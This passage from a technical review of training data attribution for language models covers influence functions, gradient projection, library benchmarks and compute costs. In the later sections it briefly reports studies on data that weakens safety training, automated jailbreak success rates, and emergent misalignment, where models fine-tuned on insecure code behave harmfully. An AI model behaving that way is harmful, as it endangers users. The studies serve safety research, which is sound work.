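This argument does not cover random projections, because their directions are chosen without regard to curvature. On average, projecting onto k random directions out of p keeps a fraction k/p of each eigenvector's squared length, whatever its eigenvalue. For a 4,096-by-4,096 layer and k = 4,096, that fraction is 1/4,096. The argument therefore supports the PCA version of LoGra, which uses high-curvature directions, but not the random version that Choe and colleagues used for their large language models.

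Random projections need a different justification, and Hu and colleagues supply one. They show that with damping, k no longer has to match the rank of H. It has to be on the order of d_λ/ε², where ε sets the allowed error and

d_λ = Σ_j λ_j / (λ_j + λ)

is the effective dimension. This is the sum of the fractions by which damping scales each direction. It counts a direction as nearly 1 if its eigenvalue is far above λ and nearly 0 if it is far below. In a low-curvature direction, λ dominates both the original matrix and the projected one, so even a large relative error in the curvature barely changes the inverse. Random projection can therefore work without finding the important directions, as long as k is large enough for the number of them.

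The effective dimension can be much smaller than the rank. If H has 5,000 eigenvalues that fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and λ is 0.01, the effective dimension is about 390. Hu and colleagues also prove that for some curvature matrices, the order of k cannot be reduced if the projection has normally distributed entries.

As with plain inner products, the error bound scales with the sizes of the two gradients, measured here by their undamped self-influence, not with the score itself.

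Hu and colleagues tested the theory on three small image classifiers with 5,000 training examples each. The error began to fall as predicted once k was on the order of the effective dimension. But the damping that gave the smallest projection error did not give the best LDS, which usually came from an intermediate λ. Projected and full scores can therefore agree closely just because heavy damping has made both insensitive to the curvature. Hu and colleagues recommend choosing λ first, by testing LDS with a large k, and then setting k to between 10 and 100 times the effective dimension. In the example with 5,000 eigenvalues, k would be between 3,900 and 39,000.

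### Two further sources of error

Projecting activations and output gradients separately makes k grow faster as the guaranteed error ε shrinks. P_a and P_g must each be accurate enough on their own, so k_a and k_g both grow as 1/ε², and their product k grows as 1/ε⁴. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes 16 times as many numbers with a factor projection, compared with 4 times as many with a dense projection. The proof assumes K-FAC's form of the curvature, so it does not cover LoGra, which computes the curvature directly from projected gradients. Hu and colleagues leave EK-FAC's corrected eigenvalues as an open problem.

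Another error can arise when a query's gradient has a component perpendicular to every training gradient. This component doesn't affect the exact score, but a random projection mixes it with the other components, so it leaks into the approximate score. The guarantee against this leakage again requires k to be on the order of the rank of H, and its error bound grows as λ shrinks. In Hu and colleagues' small experiments, the leakage fell quickly as k increased, but those experiments don't show how large it is for a language model.

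### Full and projected scores against retraining

The most direct evidence for language models comes from Liu and colleagues, who ran EK-FAC with and without factor projection in the same library and compared both with leave-one-out retraining. They trained all the parameters of three pretrained models for one pass over 512 Wikipedia sequences of 128 tokens each, which took 16 AdamW updates. They then replayed each run 50 times, leaving a different sequence out of its batch each time, and measured how the loss changed on 64 held-out query sequences. For each query, they computed the rank correlation between the 50 influence scores and the 50 measured changes, then averaged the correlations over the queries.

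They also tested AdamW-influence, which follows an example's effect through the later training steps. Its compressed versions average the scores from ten random masks, each with 512 or 8,192 gradient entries per layer. The table gives the average correlation and the time to score all 64 queries on one B200 GPU.

| | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, full | 0.664 in 17 s | 0.434 in 447 s | 0.402 in 3,444 s |
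| EK-FAC, projected to 64 × 64 | 0.699 in 15 s | 0.420 in 50 s | 0.303 in 126 s |
| AdamW-influence, masks of 512 | 0.680 in 10 s | 0.526 in 51 s | 0.437 in 73 s |
| AdamW-influence, masks of 8,192 | 0.762 in 28 s | 0.639 in 103 s | 0.633 in 170 s |
| AdamW-influence, full | 0.845 in 1,137 s | out of memory | out of memory |

For EK-FAC, projection made little difference on the two smaller models but lowered the correlation by a quarter on the largest. This is expected, because projection keeps 4,096 numbers per weight matrix whatever its size. A 768-by-768 matrix in GPT-2 therefore shrinks by a factor of 144, and a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix in OLMo-3-7B by a factor of 4,096. Increasing the masks from 512 to 8,192 entries likewise made more difference on larger models, raising the correlation by 12% on GPT-2, 21% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 45% on OLMo-3-7B. The LDS results for GraSS, LoRIF and Heo and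 colleagues' EOGP also show that accuracy depends on how many numbers a method keeps and which ones.

Projection's apparent gain of 0.035 on GPT-2 and loss of 0.014 on Qwen2.5-1.5B could easily be noise. With 50 removals, the correlation for a single query has a typical sampling error of roughly 0.1. Averaging over 64 queries reduces this error, but the reduction is limited because they all share the same 50 removals. Each model also had only one random seed. Bergson's separate implementation of full EK-FAC scored 0.681 on GPT-2 and 0.432 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and changing the software alone moved the GPT-2 result by 0.017. The loss of 0.099 on OLMo-3-7B is more likely to be real, but the experiment needs to be repeated with other seeds.

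Damping may also have differed between the two versions. Liu and colleagues set the damping term λ to 0.1 times the mean eigenvalue of each layer's curvature. Projection leaves the sum of the eigenvalues about the same but reduces their number, so it raises the mean. If the library computed the mean after projection, damping was about 144 times stronger for the projected 768-by-768 matrices in GPT-2 and 4,096 times stronger for the 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in OLMo-3-7B. The comparison would then measure the combined effect of projection and stronger damping.

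Results on a dataset this small may also understate how much accuracy compression loses. The gradients of 512 training examples span at most 512 dimensions in each layer, and the projection keeps 4,096 numbers, so in principle it can keep all the examples distinct. The gradients of the millions of examples in a pretraining corpus would have to fit in the same 4,096 dimensions.

The largest differences in the table are between the two estimators, AdamW-influence and EK-FAC. With masks of 8,192 entries, AdamW-influence was more accurate than full EK-FAC on all three models, and on OLMo-3-7B it was also 20 times faster. The test suits AdamW-influence because the measured changes come from replaying one short AdamW run, which the method models step by step. AdamW-influence also needs a record of the training run, whereas EK-FAC needs only the final model. Researchers who have such a record may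 gain more from a better estimator than from keeping full gradients.

### Choosing layers instead of projecting all of them

Another way to compress a gradient is to keep some layers in full and drop the others. Hinterleitner and colleagues compared this with random projection on a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, using a retrieval test that needs no retraining. They had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase 988 prompts and responses from the model's fine-tuning data. For each paraphrase, they picked five candidates with similar wording, including the original, and checked whether the original's gradient had the highest cosine similarity to the paraphrase's. In a harder version, they paraphrased only the prompt and let the model write its own response.

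The search for which layers to use started with no weight matrices and repeatedly added the one that most improved retrieval accuracy. This search is fast because the inner product of two gradients is the sum of the inner products for each matrix, so it can compute those once and test any combination by adding them up.

| | Paraphrased response | Model's own response |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.20 | 0.20 |
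| Full gradient | 0.993 | 0.218 |
| Best selection of weight matrices | 0.998 | about 0.36 |

In the paraphrased version, the best selection contained less than 5% of the parameters. Random projection with k equal to 1% of the parameters gave similarity scores almost identical to those of the full gradient, consistent with the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. But where the full gradient barely beats guessing, an accurate projection is no more useful. Hinterleitner and colleagues conclude that some layers add noise, and that leaving them out can improve on the full gradient. In the harder version, two of the three types of feed-forward matrix were among the most informative, with accuracies of about 0.25 on their own. The attention layers' value matrices did no better than guessing.

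The size of the improvement is uncertain. Hinterleitner and colleagues do not describe testing their choice of layers on separate examples, so part of the gain may come from fitting that choice to these 988 examples. It is also unclear whether the original should rank first in the harder version, since that one example may have had little effect on the model's own response. The scores are cosine similarities, without the curvature correction that influence functions use.

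Selection is much faster, at about 4 GPU hours compared with more than 900 for the projections. But setting k to 1% of the parameters means keeping 12 million numbers per example, about 26 times as many as LoGra would keep for this model at 64 × 64 per matrix. Selection is also risky for a gradient store, because someone has to choose the layers before the queries arrive, and layers that suit one kind of query may not suit another. In Hinterleitner and colleagues' results, most types of layer did about equally well on paraphrases but differed on the model's own responses.

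### Whether influence functions work on language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, argue that the uncompressed score is often not worth preserving, as all these comparisons assume it is. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA adapters on data with known groups, such as harmful instructions mixed with harmless ones, and checked whether the top-ranked training example for each query came from the query's group. They ranked examples using plain gradient inner products, two approximations of the inverse curvature (LiSSA and DataInf), and, for comparison, the similarity of the model's internal representations.

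Representation similarity did much better than the gradient-based methods on most tasks. When 8% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, the gradient-based methods put a harmful example first for at most 7.3% of the harmful queries on Llama2-7B, compared with 97.7% for representation similarity. On a set of ten grammatical transformations, the best gradient-based method reached 39% on Llama2-7B and 54% on Mistral-7B, while representation similarity reached 100% on both. The gradient-based methods did well only on easier tests, such as arithmetic problems, data in which half of the examples were harmful, and data with a single hidden trigger phrase. None of the gradients had been projected, so random projection cannot explain these failures.

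However, the tests leave open whether the scores predict the effect of removing an example. Li and colleagues assume that examples from the query's own group are the most influential, which favours a method that measures similarity. They also fine-tuned new models on the examples each method selected, and on two of three datasets the selections based on representation similarity produced better models. This is good evidence about choosing training data, but it is not a leave-one-out test.

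Their explanations are also open to question. One is that a large model's Hessian has low rank, so (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ and the curvature correction has almost no effect. Low rank alone does not imply that the effect is small. If one eigenvalue is 1 and λ is 0.1, the inverse is 0.91 in that direction and 10 in directions with no curvature. Gradients tend to be large in the few high-curvature directions, so the correction can matter a lot even if it leaves most directions unchanged. In LoRIF's GPT-2 tests, leaving out the curvature correction removed most of the LDS.

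Another of Li and colleagues' explanations is that changes in parameters do not track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama2-7B on harmless data and on harmful data moved the parameters the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model comply with harmful requests. However, influence scores also depend on the direction of a change, because they take its inner product with the query gradient. The two fine-tuned models ended up 0.18 apart, so they had moved in nearly perpendicular directions. Li and colleagues' remaining explanation, that gradients become unreliable as fine-tuning converges, fits their finding that accuracy fluctuated between checkpoints.

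Later work has used retraining to establish which data a behaviour depends on. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed every sentence their filters found that contained a given grammatical pattern or fact, then trained a second model without those sentences. They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong, and searched about 5 million training sentences for those that most influenced the correct answer relative to an incorrect one.

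The results depended heavily on the target. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the pattern. The best figures were 30% for reflexives such as "himself" and 35% for facts. Keyword search found the reflexives perfectly but did worse than the best influence method on most other targets. Many of the remaining top-ranked sentences were related to the query in other ways. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects. K-FAC was the most consistent of the three influence methods, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest.

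Sindlinger and colleagues compressed all their gradients, so it is unclear how many of the misses are due to compression. They also report a retraining result from *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) that supports the rankings. For 15 grammatical patterns, removing the most influential sentences that did not contain the pattern lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. Influence scores can therefore identify useful sentences that a search for the pattern would miss.

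The GPT-2 results of Liu and colleagues roughly suggest where the error comes from. MAGIC, which differentiates each query's loss through the entire training run and so doesn't need to approximate the curvature, reached a correlation of 0.833, close to the 0.845 of full AdamW-influence. The shortfall from 1 is probably mostly due to treating the removal of an example as a small, linear change. Full EK-FAC, which uses only the final model and an approximate curvature, reached 0.664, and projecting it caused no measurable loss. On OLMo-3-7B, full EK-FAC reached only 0.402 and projection lowered that by another 0.1, so most of the error was present before projection.

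A more accurate inverse Hessian can reduce the error that comes from the estimator. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) reports that EK-FAC scores correlate only modestly with the measured effects on a variety of datasets. Its method, ASTRA, starts an iterative solver from EK-FAC and improves the scores with a few hundred more iterations. According to Hu and colleagues, this work suggests that low-curvature directions may matter for predicting the real effect of leaving an example out. A damped projection can safely lose these directions only when the goal is to match the damped score. As estimators improve, compression may therefore reduce accuracy more than it does now.

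## Which methods run at which model size

A better estimator only helps if it fits on the available GPUs. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues ran four attribution libraries on Qwen language models with 0.5 to 110 billion parameters to test how large a model current software can handle. One of the four, dattri-LLM, is their own.

The libraries differ in whether they project gradients and whether they can shard a model (split its weights across several GPUs). Kronfluence shards the model but computes EK-FAC scores from unprojected gradients. LogIX projects gradients with LoGra but keeps a full copy of the model on every GPU. Bergson shards the model and can project gradients for plain inner products, but its EK-FAC uses unprojected gradients. Dattri-LLM shards the model and projects gradients for every method in the test, and for each layer it picks the gradient representation that needs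 fewer resources.

### Speed on four GPUs

Each run used four H200 GPUs with 141 GB of memory each. It scored 512 training sequences of 512 tokens against one query, or against four queries for the two largest models. Where a library supported projection, the runs kept 64 dimensions per side. For every configuration, Liu and colleagues used the largest power-of-two batch size that let the run finish. The table gives speeds in training sequences per second.

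| | EK-FAC version | Inner products, 3B model | Inner products, largest model finished | EK-FAC, 3B model | EK-FAC, largest model finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dattri-LLM | projected | 186 | 6.9 (110B) | 116 | 5.6 (110B) |
| LogIX | projected | 34.8 | 10.4 (32B) | 25.6 | 6.9 (32B) |
| Bergson | full | 43.2 | 4.9 (110B) | 1.0 | 0.5 (7B) |
| Kronfluence | full | 64.4 | 41.5 (7B) | 1.0 | 1.0 (3B) |

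Each library that did not reach 110 billion parameters ran out of memory at the next model size up. K-FAC without the eigenvalue correction reached the same maximum sizes.

The speed ratios for small models are a poor guide to long runs. On the 0.5-billion-parameter model, dattri-LLM computed inner products 8.9 times as fast as Bergson, but the whole job took only 0.8 seconds with dattri-LLM and 7.4 seconds with Bergson. At 110 billion parameters, the jobs took 74 and 104 seconds, a ratio of only 1.4. A few seconds of fixed overhead in Bergson would explain most of the gap on the small models and would not matter over a large corpus.

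A second test supports this reading. Each library computed projected inner products on Pythia-410M with 1,024 sequences, one GPU and the same batch size. Bergson took 39 seconds, dattri-LLM took 41 and LogIX took 68.

The hundredfold difference in EK-FAC speed at 3 billion parameters also includes the time spent fitting the curvature and finding its eigenvectors, which a library has to do only once per model. Full EK-FAC on the 3B model involves 108 matrices of 11,008 × 11,008 entries, and finding their eigenvectors probably took much of the nine minutes that Bergson and Kronfluence each ran for. With more training data, this time would be spread over more examples. When dattri-LLM ran both versions on Pythia-410M, EK-FAC took 58 seconds with projection and 223 seconds in full, so projection alone made it about four times faster.

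### Memory with and without projection

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with a batch size of one to find the least memory each library needs. They used one H200 if the model fitted on it, and four if it did not and the library could shard the model. These are the figures for EK-FAC, in gigabytes.

| | 3B | 7B | 32B | 110B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dattri-LLM, projected | 12.9 | 28.5 | 122.2 | 476 on four GPUs |
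| LogIX, projected | 8.2 | 17.8 | 69.8 | out of memory |
| Kronfluence, full | 73.7 | out of memory | out of memory | out of memory |
| Bergson, full | 90.8 | 440 on four GPUs | out of memory | out of memory |

Projection accounts for most of the difference in memory at 3 billion parameters. Based on the layer sizes, the full activation and output-gradient matrices for that model hold 14.5 billion numbers, which take 58 GB in single precision. The corrected eigenvalues, one per weight, add 11 GB, and the model itself takes 6 GB in half precision. The total, 75 GB, is close to what Kronfluence used. With projection to 64 dimensions per side, the matrices and eigenvalues together take about 12 MB.

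LogIX stops at 32 billion parameters because it cannot shard a model and needs a full copy on each GPU. The next model has 72.7 billion parameters, and its weights take 145 GB in half precision, slightly more than one H200 holds, so adding three more GPUs does not help. Bergson can shard, and it completed plain inner products at 110 billion parameters with 354 GB, less than the 476 GB that dattri-LLM used for the same task. Bergson's EK-FAC stopped at 7 billion parameters because of the full-size curvature matrices.

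The remaining differences come from the implementations. LogIX and dattri-LLM both project gradients from activations, and they used the same batch sizes in the speed test. Dattri-LLM still ran EK-FAC 6.8 times as fast as LogIX on the smallest model and 2.3 times as fast at 32 billion parameters. But LogIX used 52 GB less memory at 32 billion parameters, most of the size of a half-precision copy of the model's weight gradients. Dattri-LLM may therefore have kept the summed weight gradients during this test, although it has an optional mode that avoids computing them.

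The Qwen test also left out Bergson's implementation of TrackStar, the Bergson method most comparable to projected EK-FAC. TrackStar avoids the large matrices by computing curvature from projected gradients. In Liu and colleagues' leave-one-out test on OLMo-3-7B, it used 56 GB and reached a correlation of 0.374, compared with 0.303 for dattri-LLM's projected EK-FAC, but it took 368 seconds rather than 126. Bergson's users may therefore be able to account for curvature on models well above 7 billion parameters.

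### Different limits in Bergson's own paper

Quirke and colleagues, who built Bergson, published a comparison in June 2026, before dattri-LLM existed. They tested how large a model each library could handle without modification on one machine with eight A100 GPUs. Bergson and Kronfluence both completed EK-FAC at 14 billion parameters. For plain inner products, Bergson reached 72 billion and Kronfluence 32 billion.

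For Kronfluence, these limits are much higher than the 3 and 7 billion parameters in the later test. Hardware alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because eight 80 GB A100s have only 13% more memory than four H200s. Liu and colleagues' figures suggest that the software setup also mattered. At a batch size of one, Kronfluence computed inner products for the 14-billion-parameter model on a single H200, using 85 GB, but in the speed test it ran out of memory on the same model with four H200s. An "out of memory" entry therefore shows only that one configuration failed, and a user with different sharding settings might succeed.

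Both comparisons come from developers of one of the competing libraries, who know their own software best. In both, the largest model on which full EK-FAC can run on a single machine is somewhere between 3 and 14 billion parameters, while inner products can be computed for models of 72 billion or more.

A model's type matters as well as its size. All the Qwen models in the test are dense, so every token passes through every weight. Many large open models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward weights. Quirke and colleagues report that neither Bergson nor Kronfluence tracks the experts in recent models that store them all in one combined parameter. For those models, the scores would leave out most of the weights.

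### Recent studies that depend on small gradients

In their October 2026 study, Reddy and colleagues used SimpleLoRIF to find fine-tuning data that weakens safety training, by comparing each example's gradient with those of 43,469 unsafe responses. When they fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters without the closest-matching fifth of the data, an automated jailbreak attack succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 47.7% after training on all the data. When a language model judge chose the same amount of data to remove, the attack succeeded 47.3% of the time.

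The judge and the gradient method removed different examples. The judge removed between 15.4% and 15.6% of each of three mathematics collections, while the gradient method removed 7.9% of one, 17.2% of another and 19.4% of the third. Failed Python runs and simple word problems were unusually common among the mathematics examples that the gradient method removed. Reddy and colleagues do not claim that these features cause the loss of safety.

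They also tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code starts to behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. They took 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones, and scored each by how closely its gradient aligned with the gradients of the model's harmful replies. For a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time. For a Qwen model, the figure was only 60.4%, compared with 50% by chance.

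Other studies need to compare training examples with each other, which is where a store of small gradients helps most. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, start from the problem that influence scores are usually added up over a group. Two near-identical examples then count twice, although the second teaches the model little. Write u_x = H⁻¹∇L(x) for the parameter shift that example x causes, and H_q for the Hessian of the query's loss. Adding a group S to the training data changes that loss by approximately

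−(1/N) Σ_x ∇L(q) · u_x + (1/(2N²)) Σ_x Σ_y u_xᵀ H_q u_y,

with x and y running over S. The first sum is the usual influence score. The double sum corrects it for pairs of examples that affect the query in the same way. If the group contains the same example twice, the first sum doubles and the correction quadruples, so the predicted benefit grows less than twofold.

To choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, Heo and colleagues add one example at a time, always taking the one that scores best given those already chosen. Picking 13,534 examples from about 270,000 this way takes roughly 3.6 billion inner products. The search took about 50 seconds per task with LoGra's projected gradients. Each inner product would need 8 billion multiplications if it used full gradients.

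With the correction, models trained on the selected data averaged 66.9 over seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for random data and 57.3 for the examples with the highest individual scores. So a ranking that is reasonable for individual examples can still produce a worse training set than random selection. Computing the LoGra gradients took 22 GPU hours on A6000 cards, while LESS took 306 on the same data and averaged 61.2.

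Researchers can also make gradients small by training only adapters. MAGIC, which differentiates through the entire training run, ran out of memory when Liu and colleagues trained all the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one 183 GB GPU. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning only LoRA adapters on 130 million tokens, largely from hazardous biology text. They then retrained without the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked as most helpful for a biosecurity test. The loss on that test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed random tokens.

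### Using a smaller model for the gradients

All these methods still run every training example forward and backward through a model, and projection does not remove that computation. Reducing compute further requires running only part of the model or using a smaller one.

Reddy and colleagues shortened the backward pass and also computed gradients on a small model. They limited the backward pass to four transformer blocks because, on a mathematics test, two gave noticeably worse results and six or eight added little. Even removing the backward pass completely would reduce the arithmetic by at most a factor of three. They computed every gradient on a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used the filtered data to train other models, including some from the Llama and Olmo families. On the mathematics test, computing gradients on a smaller model had reduced accuracy too much, so a small model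 that works for safety filtering may fail on other tasks.

Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, build the stand-in from the target model itself. Their method, Iprox, replaces each weight matrix W with a product AB of two thinner matrices. The usual way to choose A and B is to minimise the error in the weights, but in a small test this damaged influence scores long before it affected the loss. Iprox instead minimises

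‖C_g^(1/2) (W − AB) C_a^(1/2)‖²,

where C_a and C_g are the same second-moment matrices of activations and output gradients that K-FAC uses. Errors then count most where activations are large and the loss is sensitive. A short round of training follows, in which the proxy learns to match the target model's gradients and outputs.

For Llama3.2-3B, scoring the data took about 90 minutes with the model itself and 43 to 51 minutes with Iprox, including building the proxy. Training on data selected with a 2.5-billion-parameter proxy gave an average of 48.97 on three benchmarks, compared with 49.05 for data selected with the full model. A 1.3-billion-parameter proxy gave 47.54, hardly better than the 47.35 from the ready-made Llama3.2-1B, which took 40 minutes to score the data. The main results include no random-selection baseline, so it is hard to tell how much data selection contributed to these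 scores.

The saving is therefore about a factor of two for target models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues expect a limit to how far proxies can shrink, because earlier work found that quality drops sharply once the rank falls below about 10% of the original.

*Two for the Price of One* (Makni, Ponomareva and Mazumder, 2026) uses the same weighted error but sets individual weights to zero instead of lowering the rank. On Qwen3-4B with half of the weights removed, the pruned model's gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 with the original model's. A low-rank model of the same size, built with only the first stage of Iprox, reached 0.15. Iprox's later training stage would presumably narrow this gap.

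Pruning also works with LoGra. Makni and colleagues pruned the feed-forward layers of Qwen3-4B to two nonzero weights in every four, added a small low-rank correction, and computed LoGra scores on the result. For a typical query, the ranking of training examples had a correlation of 0.80 with the unpruned model's ranking, and the two rankings shared 60% of their top 5%.

It is less clear that pruning helps in practice. A model fine-tuned on data chosen by a pruned Llama-3.2-3B answered 49.4% of 1,080 reasoning questions correctly, compared with 49.5% for data chosen by the unpruned model and 48.9% for random data. With so few questions, differences this small could be chance. GPUs have special support for the two-in-four pattern, but the paper cites a speedup of only 1.32 times for generating text with Llama-3-8B. The backward pass may gain less because it multiplies by the transposed weights,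 where the pattern generally does not hold.

### How far this is from a pretraining corpus

The 110-billion-parameter runs show that the software works at that size, but they covered only 262,144 tokens. Other runs have searched more data with smaller models. Grosse and colleagues scanned about 5 billion tokens for models of up to 52 billion parameters, and LoRIF's 70-billion-parameter run covered 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Chang and colleagues searched the most data, using an 8-billion-parameter model and 160 billion tokens, about 1% of the 15 trillion used to train Llama 3.

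dattri-LLM computed inner products on the 110-billion-parameter model at about 3,500 tokens per second on four H200s. At that speed, 15 trillion tokens would take 4.7 million GPU hours. Better software could not reduce this much, because the forward pass and the backward flow of error signals alone use around 40% of the GPUs' peak rate. The work does divide well. Quirke and colleagues point out that separate groups of GPUs can process separate parts of the dataset without communicating. With 10,000 H200s and no losses from scaling, the pass would take about 20 days. A company that can train such a model could afford this, but few academic groups could.

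Compute is now a bigger obstacle than disk space. At 512 tokens per example, 15 trillion tokens make 29 billion examples. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the one-bit method EOGP stores 116 KB per example, or 3.4 petabytes in total. Storing that would cost about $75,000 a month at the 2024 price that Choe and colleagues used. Running the examples through the model would take about 2 million GPU hours at dattri-LLM's EK-FAC speed, which would cost $4 million even at $2 an hour. Using a proxy that halved the time would still cost $2 million.

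Collecting the gradients during training would avoid the separate pass. Bergson has a tool that does this, and Quirke and colleagues estimate it adds 17% to the running time. Only the model's developer can use it, and the saved gradients suit TracIn or AdamW-influence but not EK-FAC or LoGra, which need gradients at the final checkpoint.
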